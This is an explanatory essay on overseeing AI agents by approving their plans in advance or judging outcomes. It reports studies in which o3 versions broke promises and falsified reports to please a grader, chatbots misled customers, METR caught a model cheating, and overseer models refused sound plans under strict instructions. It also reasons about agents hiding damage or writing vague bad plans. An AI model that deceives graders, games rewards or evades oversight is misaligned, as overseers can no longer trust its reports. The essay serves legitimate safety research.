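| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only these would not have noticed that one chatbot was misleading its customers. But the outcome in this study was unusually easy to determine because a product either had the required feature or did not. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that consequences would be harder to simulate when they unfold over many stages.

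Basing approval on outcomes helped in RLHS but brought the trick back in the loan experiment, because the two settings had different flaws. In the shop, the customers' forecasts were wrong, but the outcome was a good measure of what they wanted. In the loan experiment, the outcome was a bad measure because it rewarded decisions based on nationality, so giving the overseer more information about it could only strengthen the wrong incentive.

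The methods also reduce different kinds of reward hacking. MONA does not prevent an agent from misleading a rater within a single conversation, but RLHS makes doing so less rewarding. MONA removes the reward for preparing a trick that will work several steps later, and hindsight feedback can restore that reward. An agent with enough time might arrange for the overseer to see only favorable outcomes, much as scientists can leave out disappointing results.

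Farquhar and colleagues discuss RLHS and conclude that forecasts will be safer for future superhuman systems if developers find other ways to catch deception within a single step. Hindsight looks like the better choice for a shopping assistant whose claims anyone can check against a product list.

### Learning to please the grader

Training may also teach a model a more general tendency to do whatever the grader rewards. A grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as a set of automatic tests or a human overseer. This tendency is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards good work, a model that has it behaves the same as a model whose goal is to do the job well.

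In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research tested whether models try to please their grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents to give them opposite beliefs. For example, one copy learned that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and that users preferred double ones, while the other learned the reverse. If both copies tend to follow the grader's preference, the model is probably trying to please the grader.

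They applied this test to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents described a conflict between users and the leadership, the results changed much less over training, so it is less likely that the trend arose simply because later versions were better at absorbing the documents. The trend was strong in some evaluations but weak or mixed in others.

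The researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the job only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty | Told the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

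The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second task, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result. The late version could therefore look very honest or very dishonest depending on what it thought the grader wanted.

These figures do not measure how often released models break promises, because the versions tested had no safety training. But Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from newer models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with the same agent software. This weakens the 2025 argument that developers can wait before adopting methods like MONA, although METR did catch the cheating it counted.

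Højmark and colleagues did not test a model trained with MONA. Such a model would have less to gain from preparing tricks for later, but its overseer also grades it, so the model could learn to seek the overseer's approval for its own sake. It would then have a reason to propose plans the overseer finds easy to like, even when it could find better ones.

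## How well people and models judge AI plans in advance

Approval in advance is only as good as the forecast behind it. Some researchers have measured the accuracy of such forecasts by comparing them with what happened when somebody carried out the plan, while others have compared a model's judgments with those of human experts, which measures only agreement.

Most of the evidence is about ideas for machine-learning research, where an experiment may take only a few hours and a computer can often score the result.

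### Ideas rated before and after the work

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) follows up the same team's earlier study. In that study, 49 researchers and an agent built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed ideas for research on language models, and 79 reviewers rated the ideas without knowing who had written them. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the researchers' ideas.

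In the second study, 43 other researchers each carried out one idea, with 19 ideas coming from people and 24 from the model. Each researcher chose a topic, was randomly assigned an idea on it, and could adjust the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper. A new group of 58 reviewers then rated the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

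| Average rating (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Reviewers scored the model's ideas above the human ideas on all four measures before the projects were carried out, and below them on all four afterwards. With only 43 projects, the human ideas' higher final scores could be due to chance. But the scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more on every measure, so the first reviewers had overrated them relative to the human ideas.

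The first ratings also poorly predicted how individual ideas would be rated after the work was done. The correlation between the overall ratings before and after the work was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for the model's. Both estimates are imprecise enough to be compatible with a true correlation of 0.3. Disagreement among reviewers also pulls such correlations towards zero.

Reviewers who saw only a plan often assumed that the method would work. One wrote "This is pretty hard to predict" and then described what the paper would be worth if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers of the finished work could see whether the experiments had succeeded. They also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that the first group had almost entirely overlooked.

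Some plans were attractive because they promised things that were hard to deliver. One of the model's ideas impressed a reviewer by calling for native speakers of several languages to judge the results, but the researcher who carried it out used a language model instead to save time and money. Researchers replaced the human evaluation in this way for six of the model's ideas, but leaving those six out did not change the main result. Another of the model's plans relied on a dataset that does not exist.

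The second set of ratings is still opinion, though the reviewers based it on real results. All the ideas were about how to prompt language models, and the model that proposed them is now old. The study is therefore better evidence about how people judge plausible plans than about the quality of current models' ideas.

### Predicting which idea will work

A stricter test is to have forecasters predict a measured result. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected 1,585 pairs of competing methods from conference papers. The task was to predict which method in each pair had won on more benchmarks. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. The trained model chose correctly 77% of the time.

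The team also gave 45 difficult pairs to human experts, with five experts judging each pair. The majority of the experts chose correctly for 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system chose correctly for 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, the size of the system's advantage is uncertain. Complex mathematics often misled the experts when the more mathematical method was the worse one.

Models without the special training scored around 50%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. This may be too harsh, because they asked each question twice, swapping the order of the two ideas, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed afresh each time would have scored 25%.

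Published papers also leave out many ideas that failed. Wen and colleagues partly addressed this by testing their system on 33 comparisons from then-unpublished projects that Si and colleagues had commissioned. The system got 21 right, or 63.6%. This is encouraging, but 33 comparisons are too few to rule out luck.

Training on past outcomes also helped in a larger dataset. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. After training, a small model reached 77.1% accuracy on the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, which had no such training.

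Newer models do fairly well without it. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well five models could predict the effects of 288 changes to programs for eight data-science competitions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It was right 82% of the time about whether a change would help or hurt, and its predictions accounted for 49% of the variation in results. Under a simple statistical model, choosing the idea Opus 5.5 rated highest from a large pool would capture about 70% of the gain from choosing the best one.

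These results probably overstate how well Opus would choose among serious proposals. In half of the cases, Bansal and colleagues asked for changes that would make the program worse, so the pool included more bad ideas than a researcher would normally consider. As with grant applications, separating good proposals from bad ones is easier than ranking the good ones. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. Opus's predictions accounted for 94% of the variation in a task about detecting toxic comments but only 39% in one about identifying dog breeds.

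When Opus predicted that a change would improve the score by 1 standard deviation, the actual improvement averaged about 0.8, so its forecasts were slightly too bold, if anything. The 0.8 comes from dividing 0.49 by 0.61, the amount Opus's predictions rose for each unit of actual improvement. All five models seemed to underestimate large changes. When a change improved the score by 2 standard deviations, for example, Opus had predicted about 1.2. This does not show that Opus was too cautious, because any sensible forecaster who is unsure will make predictions that vary less than the results.

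According to *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), a model ranked proposed changes more accurately when it had access to records of similar past experiments. Its rankings improved in all five research settings tested, and their correlation with the true ranking rose by 0.27 on average.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models the results of earlier experiments in a project and asked them to predict the score of another one. Across 1,173 experiments, the best models closed about half the gap between the error from naively guessing that the score would be the same as last time and the error that random variation makes unavoidable.

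Jaffe and Sherburn also compared models with people at choosing experiments. On eight research tasks, the best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The models and the experts saw the results of each experiment before choosing the next, so the comparison measures how well they learn from results as well as how well they forecast. The tasks had clear scores and quick feedback, unlike much research. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the advantage of two earlier models fell by roughly half or more, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

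### Experts who agree and are wrong

In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and measures which does better. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes 15 experts who predicted the results of such tests. They were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote picked the winner in 24 of 50 tests. Their confident predictions were no more accurate than the rest.

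Yet the experts agreed with one another fairly well. Their ICC of 0.54 is higher than any of the single-reviewer figures for grant proposals. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of 15 such experts would have a reliability of about 0.95, which most researchers would call excellent. But the experts shared mistaken ideas about what makes a page succeed, so averaging their opinions only measured those ideas more precisely.

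*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, treating the preferences of experienced researchers as the right answer. On 92 pairs, Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while the estimated agreement among people was 77%. The researchers had discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the team kept only the preferences that the researchers were very confident in. Both steps raise human agreement whether or not the preferred proposals would have turned out better. Fable's lower score therefore shows that its preferences differ from the researchers', but not that it is worse at predicting which proposals will succeed.

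### Language models as grant reviewers

Tests of models on grant applications also measure agreement. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* uses 142 applications from 1994 for Swedish medical fellowships. Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold made these applications famous in 1997 by showing that women had to be substantially more productive than men to receive comparable scores.

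Several models scored each application five times, without seeing the applicant's personal details. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.22 with the reviewers' scores, and the highest correlation was 0.33. The correlation between two human panels was 0.62, though only 26 applications had gone to two panels. A model that matched the 1994 reviewers more closely would not necessarily be a better judge, since it might reproduce their bias against women.

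*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, on 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The best model's scores correlated at 0.19 with an individual reviewer's, nearly as high as the correlation of 0.24 between two human reviewers. Given two applications, the model would give a higher score to the one with the better average human score about 57 to 61% of the time.

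The model did worse when compared with members of the final selection panels. Its scores had a correlation of 0.14 with those of an individual panel member, compared with 0.38 between two panel members. But panel members had read the same reviews before scoring, which would make them agree more with one another even if the reviews were wrong.

Both studies used fairly small models that can run on a secure computer, because applications are confidential. The British models also saw only two sections of each application. Stronger models with the full text might agree more closely with reviewers. Thelwall and colleagues suggest using models to identify the weakest applications, as the Spanish foundation La Caixa already does. Two people there check each application the model marks as weak before the foundation rejects it.

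### Whether models prefer familiar ideas

In the Swedish test, models agreed with reviewers about as closely when they saw only the title and summary as when they read the whole proposal. They may have been responding to the topic and general impression rather than checking the methods. If so, a well-written summary might raise an application's score, but neither grant study rewrote proposals to test this. Nor did either study test whether the models marked down unconventional proposals. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research in which models reviewing papers focused too much on technical validity and paid less attention to novelty than human experts did.

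*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of a preference for familiar ideas. Six models read recent papers on language technology and proposed 415 small follow-up experiments. They predicted whether each result would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they seemed. New copies of the models then made the same judgments from the paper and the written plans alone. A separate agent attempted every experiment, including those ranked last.

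The copies tended to rank obvious experiments higher. Compared with random picks, their first choices were less often non-obvious experiments that went beyond the original paper. Such experiments were less likely to produce the predicted result, but at least as likely as the others to be sound, new and valuable. A judge who favored plans that seemed likely to come out as predicted would therefore have passed over some equally worthwhile ones.

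Kanke used models to decide which experiments were obvious and which were valuable, so human researchers might have judged them differently. The models that rated value after seeing the results were also biased toward obvious experiments, but non-obvious ones were still found worthwhile at least as often.

The agents that designed the experiments showed no sign of having useful private knowledge. Their forecasts were more accurate than a forecast based only on how often such predictions came true, with an average Brier score of 0.192 compared with 0.240 (lower is better), but not measurably more accurate than those of new copies of the same models that had read only the paper and the plans. Kanke notes that each plan had to be complete enough for another agent to carry out. That much detail may have given the new copies most of what the designers knew.

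Models also propose mostly familiar ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify 540 of the final solutions from their research tasks and found none with a component new to the literature. The human experts' solutions had no new components either, so the tasks may have rewarded careful combinations of known methods.

### Approving too much or refusing too much

An overseer who approves or refuses plans one at a time also has to decide how good a plan must be to be approved. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on this by having them classify 1,099 proposals as sound or weak. The proposals were reconstructed from papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations, with the results removed. Reviewers of the original papers had rated the methods as clearly sound in 641 cases and clearly weak in 458.

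| Instructions to the model | Weak proposals approved | Sound proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.0% | 91.8% |
| Reject unless clearly strong | 19.9% | 36.2% |

With ordinary instructions, the models approved far too many proposals. Strict instructions made them refuse far too many, without making them better at telling sound proposals from weak ones. They approved sound proposals more often than weak ones by 18 percentage points with ordinary instructions and 16 with strict ones. On this set of proposals, the models were right about 64% of the time with ordinary instructions and 54% with strict ones. Approving every proposal would have been right 58% of the time.

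Under the strict instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 still approved 66% of the sound proposals and rejected 72% of the weak ones, but GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. Telling an AI overseer to be careful may therefore make it reject more plans without making it look harder for flaws.

This is another test of agreement. The original reviewers had seen the results, which may have influenced their view of the methods. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. With ordinary instructions, the models still approved 65% of the proposals these researchers judged weak. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

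How much each kind of error matters depends on how common flawed plans are. Suppose an agent proposes 100 plans, 90 sound and 10 flawed, and the overseer makes errors at the average rates in the table. With ordinary instructions, it would approve about 83 sound plans and 7 flawed ones. With strict instructions, it would approve about 33 sound plans and 2 flawed ones. The strict instructions would stop five more flawed plans but also block 50 more sound ones.

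None of these studies observed people approving plans from an agent they were using at work. The closest evidence comes from the first study by Si and colleagues, in which reviewers often gave a plan the benefit of the doubt. Users have even more reason to do so, since refusing a plan delays their own work. A user who has approved many good plans may also stop reading them carefully. But someone responsible for a company's database may refuse anything unfamiliar. Approving without checking is plausibly the more common mistake in everyday use, but evidence from paid reviewers of research ideas can't establish that.

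A developer's records of how often users approve plans would not settle the question either. Suppose 5 of an agent's 100 plans are flawed and two users each approve 95. The first reads every plan and refuses the five flawed ones. The second refuses five at random, so each flawed plan has only a 5% chance of being stopped. Their approval rates are identical, so to tell them apart, a developer could add harmless test plans with known flaws and count how many each user catches. The developer could also count how many sound plans each user refuses, since a user might catch more flaws just by refusing more plans.

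## Which causes of caution carry over to approving AI plans

Grant panels can be cautious for at least five reasons. Applicants know things they can't put on paper, reviewers' judgments are very noisy, people get blamed for visible failures, there isn't enough money to fund every good proposal, and applicants learn to submit what gets approved. Some of these causes are weaker when an overseer approves an AI system's plans, and at least one is probably stronger.

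### Private knowledge and noisy judgment

Gross and Bergstrom trace much of the caution in grant review to beliefs that the applicant holds but the reviewers don't. An AI agent can have such beliefs too, for example from patterns it learned in training and can't put into words. But it can also share nearly everything it has read and answer as many questions as the overseer asks. If the overseer is another copy of the same model, there may be little left to convey, as in Kanke's experiments. The gap in beliefs between a capable agent and a busy person is likely to be much wider.

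Part of the argument applies only to research. In the 2021 model, a scientist who pursues an idea her field doubts and turns out to be right gains from everyone's surprise. A user who wants a faster database doesn't care whether the fix surprises anyone. Disagreement can still block a good plan. Suppose a rewrite takes 1 unit of effort and is worth 2 if it works. An agent that is 90% sure of success expects a gain of 0.8, while a user who puts the chance at 30% expects a loss of 0.4 and refuses. A user who lacks the agent's private information can also make the opposite mistake and approve a plan that the agent has reason to doubt.

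Noise is easier to reduce with AI overseers than with panels, because a developer can cheaply have a model score the same plan fifty times and average the scores. But if all the scores share the same error, the average will be precise and wrong, like the consensus of the experts who could not predict A/B tests.

### Blame, scarcity and adaptation

An engineer who approves a plan that wipes out customer records will have to explain herself, but nobody will ask about a useful plan she turned down. Suppose a plan has a 95% chance of gaining 1 unit and a 5% chance of losing 5, so it is worth 0.70 on average. If she is blamed for the loss but not credited for the gain, she weighs only the expected loss of 0.25. An AI overseer has no career to protect, but its developers can teach it the same caution. If they penalize it whenever an approved plan fails, and never find out what the refused plans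 would have achieved, its safest policy is to refuse everything. A person using an agent alone is under the opposite pressure, since refusing a plan delays her own work and any harm may fall on someone else.

Blame gives an AI agent less reason to propose cautious plans than it gives a scientist. In Gross and Bergstrom's 2024 model, scientists avoid risky projects because finding nothing looks like laziness and could lose them their livelihood. An AI agent has no livelihood to lose, and standard reinforcement learning trains it to maximize average reward, so it has no built-in reason to prefer a safe gain to a gamble with the same average. Developers can also read a log of what the agent did, so they can more easily tell hard work from idleness.

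Scarcity often disappears, because a user can approve all of an agent's plans if they are all good. It remains when AI systems propose more experiments than a laboratory can run, and the overseer's time can also be scarce. If a legible plan takes five minutes to check and an obscure one takes thirty, an overseer can check twelve legible plans or two obscure ones in an hour, so a hurried overseer has a reason to leave the obscure ones unread.

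AI systems probably adapt to their reviewers more than scientists do. A scientist may submit a few dozen proposals in a career, and if a panel dislikes her boldest idea, she can save it until she finds other funding. Training can score thousands of a model's attempts in a day, and the model may stop producing the kinds of plans that earn low approval. The overseer would then refuse fewer plans, and a developer would see no sign of caution in the approval records.

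Lindner described this effect to Filan as something MONA relies on. The first steps of a multi-step trick usually look odd, and even an overseer who can't say what is wrong with them will tend to score them lower than ordinary steps. Good plans can have odd first steps too. Filan gave the example of an unusual business plan that a simulator predicts will do very well. If the overseer is still skeptical, the agent learns to run the business less profitably.

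The agent can also adapt by making its plans more persuasive. Under MONA, the agent may explain an action before the overseer scores it, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that this can make reward hacking within a single step more likely. An explanation that merely sounds convincing may earn the same approval as one that helps the overseer understand the plan.

### Why a fair judge treats legible and obscure plans differently

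An overseer can favor one kind of plan even when blame, scarcity and dislike of the unfamiliar play no part. The numbers in the following calculation are illustrative.

Suppose plan quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and obscure plans are as good on average as legible ones. The judge forms an impression of each plan, which is its true quality plus a random error. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for legible plans and 1.5 for obscure ones. A sensible judge knows this and discounts the impression accordingly:

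expected quality = impression ÷ (1 + variance of the error)

The judge estimates a plan's quality by dividing their impression of it by 1.25 if the plan is legible and by 3.25 if it is obscure. If the judge approves plans with an expected quality above 1, the impression must exceed 1.25 for a legible plan and 3.25 for an obscure one, which very few plans achieve.

| Bar for expected quality | Plans of either kind that deserve to pass | Legible plans approved | Obscure plans approved |
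|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 13% | 4% |
| −1 | 84% | 87% | 96% |

The judge has little information about an obscure plan and so assumes it is close to average. An average plan fails a strict bar and passes a lenient one, so a strict bar favors legible plans and a lenient bar favors obscure ones. At the strict bar, an excellent plan with a quality of 2 has a 93% chance of approval if it is legible and a 20% chance if it is obscure. At the lenient bar, a bad plan with a quality of −2 has a 7% chance of approval if it is legible and an 80% chance if it is obscure.

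Grant reviewers set a strict bar because funders can afford so few projects. People approving an agent's everyday plans usually set a lenient one, because most of the plans are fine and refusing them is a nuisance. The same reasoning that leads reviewers to reject obscure research could therefore lead people to approve obscure plans. For routine work, approving without checking may be a bigger problem than caution.

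Adding overseers helps if they make different mistakes. Averaging nine independent impressions would cut the error for obscure plans from 1.5 to 0.5, the same as for legible ones. If half of the error variance came from a misunderstanding that all nine overseers shared, the error would fall only to about 1.1, and 7% of obscure plans would pass the strict bar, compared with 13% with independent errors.

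An agent trained on approval can choose which kind of plan to propose. If its reward is the quality the judge expects of the plan, a legible plan with a quality of 1 earns 0.8 on average. An obscure plan would need a quality of 2.6 to earn as much, so the agent should learn to propose the legible plan even when an obscure one is twice as good. The incentive is reversed for bad plans. A plan with a quality of −2 earns −1.6 if it is legible and only about −0.6 if it is obscure. The agent would therefore do best to explain its good plans clearly and leave its bad ones vague. An overseer who noticed this should stop assuming that obscure plans are average, and treat vagueness that the agent could have avoided as a bad sign.

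### Adding a rare disaster

The lenient result holds only if no losses are very large. Suppose that 1% of legible plans and 1% of obscure plans contain a flaw that would cause a disaster, with a loss of 100 units. The flaw is unrelated to the plan's ordinary quality. The judge spots it in 90% of the legible plans that have it but only 10% of the obscure ones, and refuses every plan where they spot it.

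Among plans in which the judge finds nothing, about 0.1% of the legible ones and about 0.9% of the obscure ones still contain the flaw, so the expected losses are 0.1 and 0.9 units respectively. The judge subtracts this loss from the plan's expected quality before comparing the result with the bar of −1.

| Cost of a disaster | Legible plans approved | Obscure plans approved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 96% |
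| 100 | 84% | 57% |
| 200 | 81% | 7% |

Legible plans gain the advantage once a disaster causes a loss of more than about 47 units. In the row with no loss, the judge has no reason to refuse a plan over the flaw. The judge refuses more obscure plans because reading them does little to rule out the danger, even though they are no more dangerous than legible ones in this example.

This reasoning depends on the loss being very large compared with the ordinary differences between plans. Research projects rarely risk a loss that large, but an AI agent that can move a company's funds may well do so.

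### Three views of the bias

One view is that the bias carries over and will do harm. If AI systems come to know more than their overseers, more of their best plans will be too hard for any overseer to follow, so the loss from refusing them will grow as the systems improve. This loss will also be hard to notice, because no one sees what a refused plan would have achieved. A trained agent also eventually stops proposing plans of that kind, just as Capecchi might never have thought of gene targeting again if his reviewers had been training him instead of advising him.

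This view is weak because there is little evidence of hidden brilliance so far. Kanke found no useful private knowledge in the models that designed experiments, and Jaffe and Sherburn found no components new to the literature in the solutions they classified. But both studies used tasks in which people could state the goal and the plan fairly completely, so we can't infer from them what an agent might contribute on a problem that its overseers barely understand.

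Others can accept that the bias carries over and reply that this is what approval is for. An agent that searches hard for a high score will find some strange plans that are brilliant and others that exploit a flaw in the scoring. Suppose it finds 10 brilliant plans worth 10 units each and 90 exploits that each do 2 units of harm. If the overseer can't tell them apart, approving them all loses 80 units, so refusing them all is the right policy, even though it gives up the equivalents of Move 37. If each exploit did only 1 unit of harm, approving them all would gain 10 units. Farquhar and colleagues likewise think the balance depends on how much good or harm each kind of strategy could do and how likely the agent is to learn it.

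The losses from caution may also be tolerable. Lindner told Filan that an agent trained on approval might become much better than people at tasks such as safety research, which would bring many of the benefits with much less of the risk. He does not claim that it would match the best that training on outcomes could achieve with a perfect reward. His view assumes that overseers understand the plans they approve. If the agent has only learned to sound clear, overseers will lose good plans that are hard to understand and get little protection in return.

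The remaining view is that the bias largely doesn't carry over, because overseers of AI have options that grant panels lack. A panel votes on a fixed document and can't ask the applicant to try part of the project first. An overseer can ask the agent why it wants to delete a table, have it try the deletion on a copy, and approve the plan one step at a time. In the calculation above, questions that reduced the error for obscure plans from 1.5 to 0.5 would remove the difference between the two kinds of plan.

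This argument is strong for ordinary software work, where copies are easy to make and mistakes show up quickly. It is weaker when the only source of answers is an agent that has been rewarded for winning approval. Some plans also look bad until several steps have been completed, like the computer Go openings that Filan mentioned. An overseer who approved one step at a time would reject such plans at the start.

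Much of the disagreement about caution arises because people have different plans in mind. People who picture an agent proposing experiments worry that a cautious overseer will block discoveries, while those who picture an agent running a power station want that caution. We need a way to tell which plans require approval in advance and which can be judged by their results.

### When to check before and when to check after

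Governments face a similar choice with dangerous activities. They can regulate an activity in advance, for instance by requiring safety equipment, or let people go ahead and make them pay for any harm. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identified four conditions that determine which works better.

If the people carrying out an activity understand its risks better than the authority does, it makes sense to let them decide how careful to be and hold them liable for the results. Liability works less well if they could do more harm than they could pay for, or if they would probably escape a lawsuit because the harm is hard to trace. Liability also costs less to administer, because courts have to act only when something goes wrong, whereas a regulator has to set and enforce rules for everyone. Shavell concluded that ordinary accidents should mostly be left to liability,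 and that serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct regulation.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put most of this into mathematics. Someone who takes care x has a chance p(x) of causing harm h, and society wants to minimize the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x) × h

Someone who has assets y, and who faces a lawsuit with probability q after causing harm, will instead minimize

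x + p(x) × q × (the smaller of h and y)

A company that could cause $10 million of harm, but has only $2 million and a 50% chance of being sued, will be as careful as if the harm were $1 million. A regulator can require more care but, in the model, can't see how much harm each company could do, so it has to set one standard for all of them. That standard is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

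An invented example with AI agents shows how the two compare. An accident would cause 4 units of harm at half of the companies that use agents and 196 units at the other half. The chance of an accident is 1 ÷ (1 + x), where x is the company's level of care, so a company that takes no care is certain to have one. All the companies can afford to pay for the harm they cause, but some accidents never lead to a lawsuit.

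| Rule | Care taken by safer companies | Care taken by more dangerous companies | Average cost of care and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Same standard for all | 9 | 9 | 19 |
| Liability, with lawsuits after half of accidents | 0.4 | 8.9 | 16.0 |
| Liability, with lawsuits after a tenth of accidents | 0 | 3.4 | 25.8 |
| Standard of 1 plus liability, with lawsuits after half of accidents | 1 | 8.9 | 15.8 |

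Liability does better than the standard when half of all accidents lead to a lawsuit, and much worse when only a tenth do. In the first case, using both is best, and the standard can be far lower because liability gives the more dangerous companies a reason to exceed it. In the second case, the regulator does best to keep the standard at 9, and adding liability changes nothing. Shavell found more generally that using both usually helps, unless the threat of paying is too weak to make anyone do more than the standard requires.

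Approving an AI's plans in advance is comparable to regulation. A company that lets an agent draft advertisements knows its business better than any outside overseer, can afford to compensate people for harm from a bad advertisement, and will hear about mistakes from its customers, so it can review the advertisements after they run and correct them. If an agent controls the chemicals in a city's water supply, the harm could far exceed the operator's assets and a slow poisoning might be hard to trace, so someone should approve changes before the agent makes them.

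Shavell also considered a regulator who knows something the companies do not about the risk. A developer may be in this position with its customers if it has found a weakness in every copy of its model. It then has a reason to require approval for certain actions even when each customer thinks its own use is harmless.

The analogy works for companies, but much less well for agents. Developers can lower an agent's reward after it causes harm, but only if they find out, and the lower reward doesn't compensate anyone for the harm. People in Shavell's model can't change their chance of being caught, but agents trained on results might learn to lower theirs by hiding the damage. Punishing an agent afterwards is therefore a poor substitute for approving its plans.

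### A proof that a computer can check

Some work is so easy to check afterwards that nobody needs to approve the plan. In October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI system's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. The proof exists in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reports that the version written for people is 1,147 pages long. A reviewer asked to approve the strategy beforehand might well have thought it hopeless. But a failed attempt would have wasted only some computing time, and a computer can check a successful proof however strange its strategy is.

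People still had to check what the computer had proved. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report on a committee of five experts who examined the result. They write that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, but the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". In early November, Douglas and colleagues were comparing the proof's definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They found that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

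So people had to be able to understand the statement of the theorem, but they did not have to understand its proof. Similarly, when an agent writes a program to pass a set of tests, an overseer can ignore how the program works only if the tests describe what people want it to do. The MONA coding experiment showed what can happen when the agent writes the tests itself. The committee also found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work it builds on, which proof checkers do not look for.

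OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organize groups to understand them. The Yang–Mills committee at first withheld the material while checking it, a controversial decision. Releasing a flawed proof does limited damage because other mathematicians can find and report the error.

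If a plan would delete the only copy of a hospital's records or release an engineered microbe outdoors, even a perfect test of the outcome would be no use, because the harm would already have happened. A result can also be easy to check but unsafe to act on. A computer could confirm that a new method breaks a widely used form of encryption, but nobody could take the method back once it was public. The decision to publish would therefore need approval in advance, even though the mathematics did not.

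### Designing approval to lose fewer good plans

Shavell's conditions and the calculations point to some ways of getting the protection of approval without refusing everything unfamiliar.

Developers can ask overseers to approve one small step at a time. Lindner argues that an agent has fewer ways to trick an overseer in one step than in ten. Over many steps, the agent can also drift into situations that nobody understands, where people are more inclined to trust the numerical reward. But a single action can be a large step. Filan points out that an agent could start another program, set up a company or give a person a goal to pursue, and the overseer might approve the goal without foreseeing how it will be pursued. It is therefore better to measure a step by how much could happen before the next check than by the number of actions. Overseers also need to look at the whole sequence now and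 then, since ten harmless-looking changes to a system's permissions could together give an agent access to everything.

Steps can also be too small to judge on their own. A Go game typically lasts about 200 moves, but Filan thinks looking ten moves ahead is often enough to make sense of a computer's odd moves. An overseer could similarly approve a short run of steps as a trial when the first one looks strange.

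Trials help most when someone can undo them. If the agent works on a copy of the database with no connection to real customers, a disaster that would have caused a loss of 100 units might cause a loss of 1. In the earlier example, the share of obscure plans that pass the lenient bar would rise from 57% to 96%. Making a backup before a deletion has much the same effect. Because some harms appear only under real conditions, a successful trial is a reason to allow a slightly larger one while continuing to check.

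Overseers should also score a plan's danger and promise separately. Suppose one plan has an expected benefit of 2 units and an expected loss of 1.5, and another has an expected benefit of 0.5 and no expected loss. Both have a net value of 0.5, but the first should be tried on a copy, while the second can go ahead. The developer can't see this difference from a single score. Separate scores also let an overseer be lenient about whether an odd idea will work and strict about whether it could do harm.

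The danger score has to cover how the plan would succeed, as well as what happens if it fails. Filan gives an example, which he attributes to Richard Ngo, of an AI system writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, correctly foresees that the book will sell, and approves it without realizing that it will turn into propaganda for AI. An overseer who asked only how promising the book is would never discover this.

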